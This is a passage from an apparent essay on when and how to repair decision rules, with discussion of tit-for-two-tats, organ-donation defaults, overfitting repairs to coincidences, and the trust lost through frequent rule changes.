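Sometimes a rule fails because of the way it works, and no list of exceptions will fix it. The parents of three children have to replace equal daily shares with a rule that keeps track of each child's total, because treating certain days differently won't solve their problem. Gigerenzer gives another example, *tit-for-tat*, a rule for dealing with someone repeatedly. A person who follows it cooperates at first and then copies the other person's last move. If both people follow it, a single hostile act can start an endless feud. *Tit-for-two-tats* prevents this by allowing retaliation only after two hostile acts in a row.

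Under the new rule, however, someone can be hostile every other time without ever suffering for it. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on whether accidental hostility or deliberate exploitation is more common. An agent who replaces a rule should therefore test the new one where she will use it. She should also compare the combined results of all her rules, since the old rule's error may have cancelled an error elsewhere, as Carla's exaggerated belief about aid made up for her partiality.

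Changing the circumstances may work better than changing the rule. Gigerenzer suggests that most people follow the rule of sticking with the default, which helps explain why only 12% of Germans have signed up as organ donors. In Austria, where the law counts everyone as a donor unless they object, 99.9% are potential donors. The Dutch government tried persuasion instead, sending 12 million letters to a population of 16 million, with almost no effect.

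Actual donation rates differ much less than these figures suggest. Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay estimated that, after accounting for other influences, countries with presumed consent have donation rates 25 to 30% higher on average. That is still a large benefit from a change that doesn't require people to reason differently. Similarly, the person who makes promises could agree at the outset when each one will lapse, so that she has fewer old promises to think about.

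### Repairing too much

An agent can easily base a repair on a coincidence. Suppose she finds three exceptions to a rule about promises and checks whether they share any of 20 features that make no difference, such as whether she made the promise by telephone. Each feature is present in half of all promises. The chance that all three exceptions share a particular feature is 1 in 8, but the chance that they share at least one of the 20 is 93%. If she treats such a feature as a warning sign, she will waste time on many ordinary promises and catch few extra exceptions. With six exceptions, the chance that they all share at least one of these features falls to 27%.

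The same problem makes detailed rules unreliable when people have little experience to learn from. She can reduce it by testing a proposed repair on promises she did not use to find the pattern. She should be especially careful after a disaster, because she will remember it more easily than the many cases the rule handled well. A disaster may be a good reason to act quickly, but one case is weak evidence about which of its features mattered.

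Frequent repairs also make a rule less useful to people who rely on it. In the example of the old promises, the new warning sign saves 10 units per 1,000 promises. If the change leaves other people unsure which promises she will keep, and that uncertainty causes a loss of 50 units, the savings will take 5,000 promises to make up for it. If she changes the rule again after every 1,000 promises, she will have a net loss of 40 units each time, even though each version of the rule is better than the one before.

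She can lose less trust by making small repairs in batches, announcing them in advance and keeping existing promises under the old rule. Waiting also gives her time to collect more cases and consider the change when she has no inconvenient promise to escape. If people's lives are at risk, she may have to change the rule at once. In that case, she can make the change temporary and set a date to review it, so that a hasty repair doesn't become permanent by neglect.
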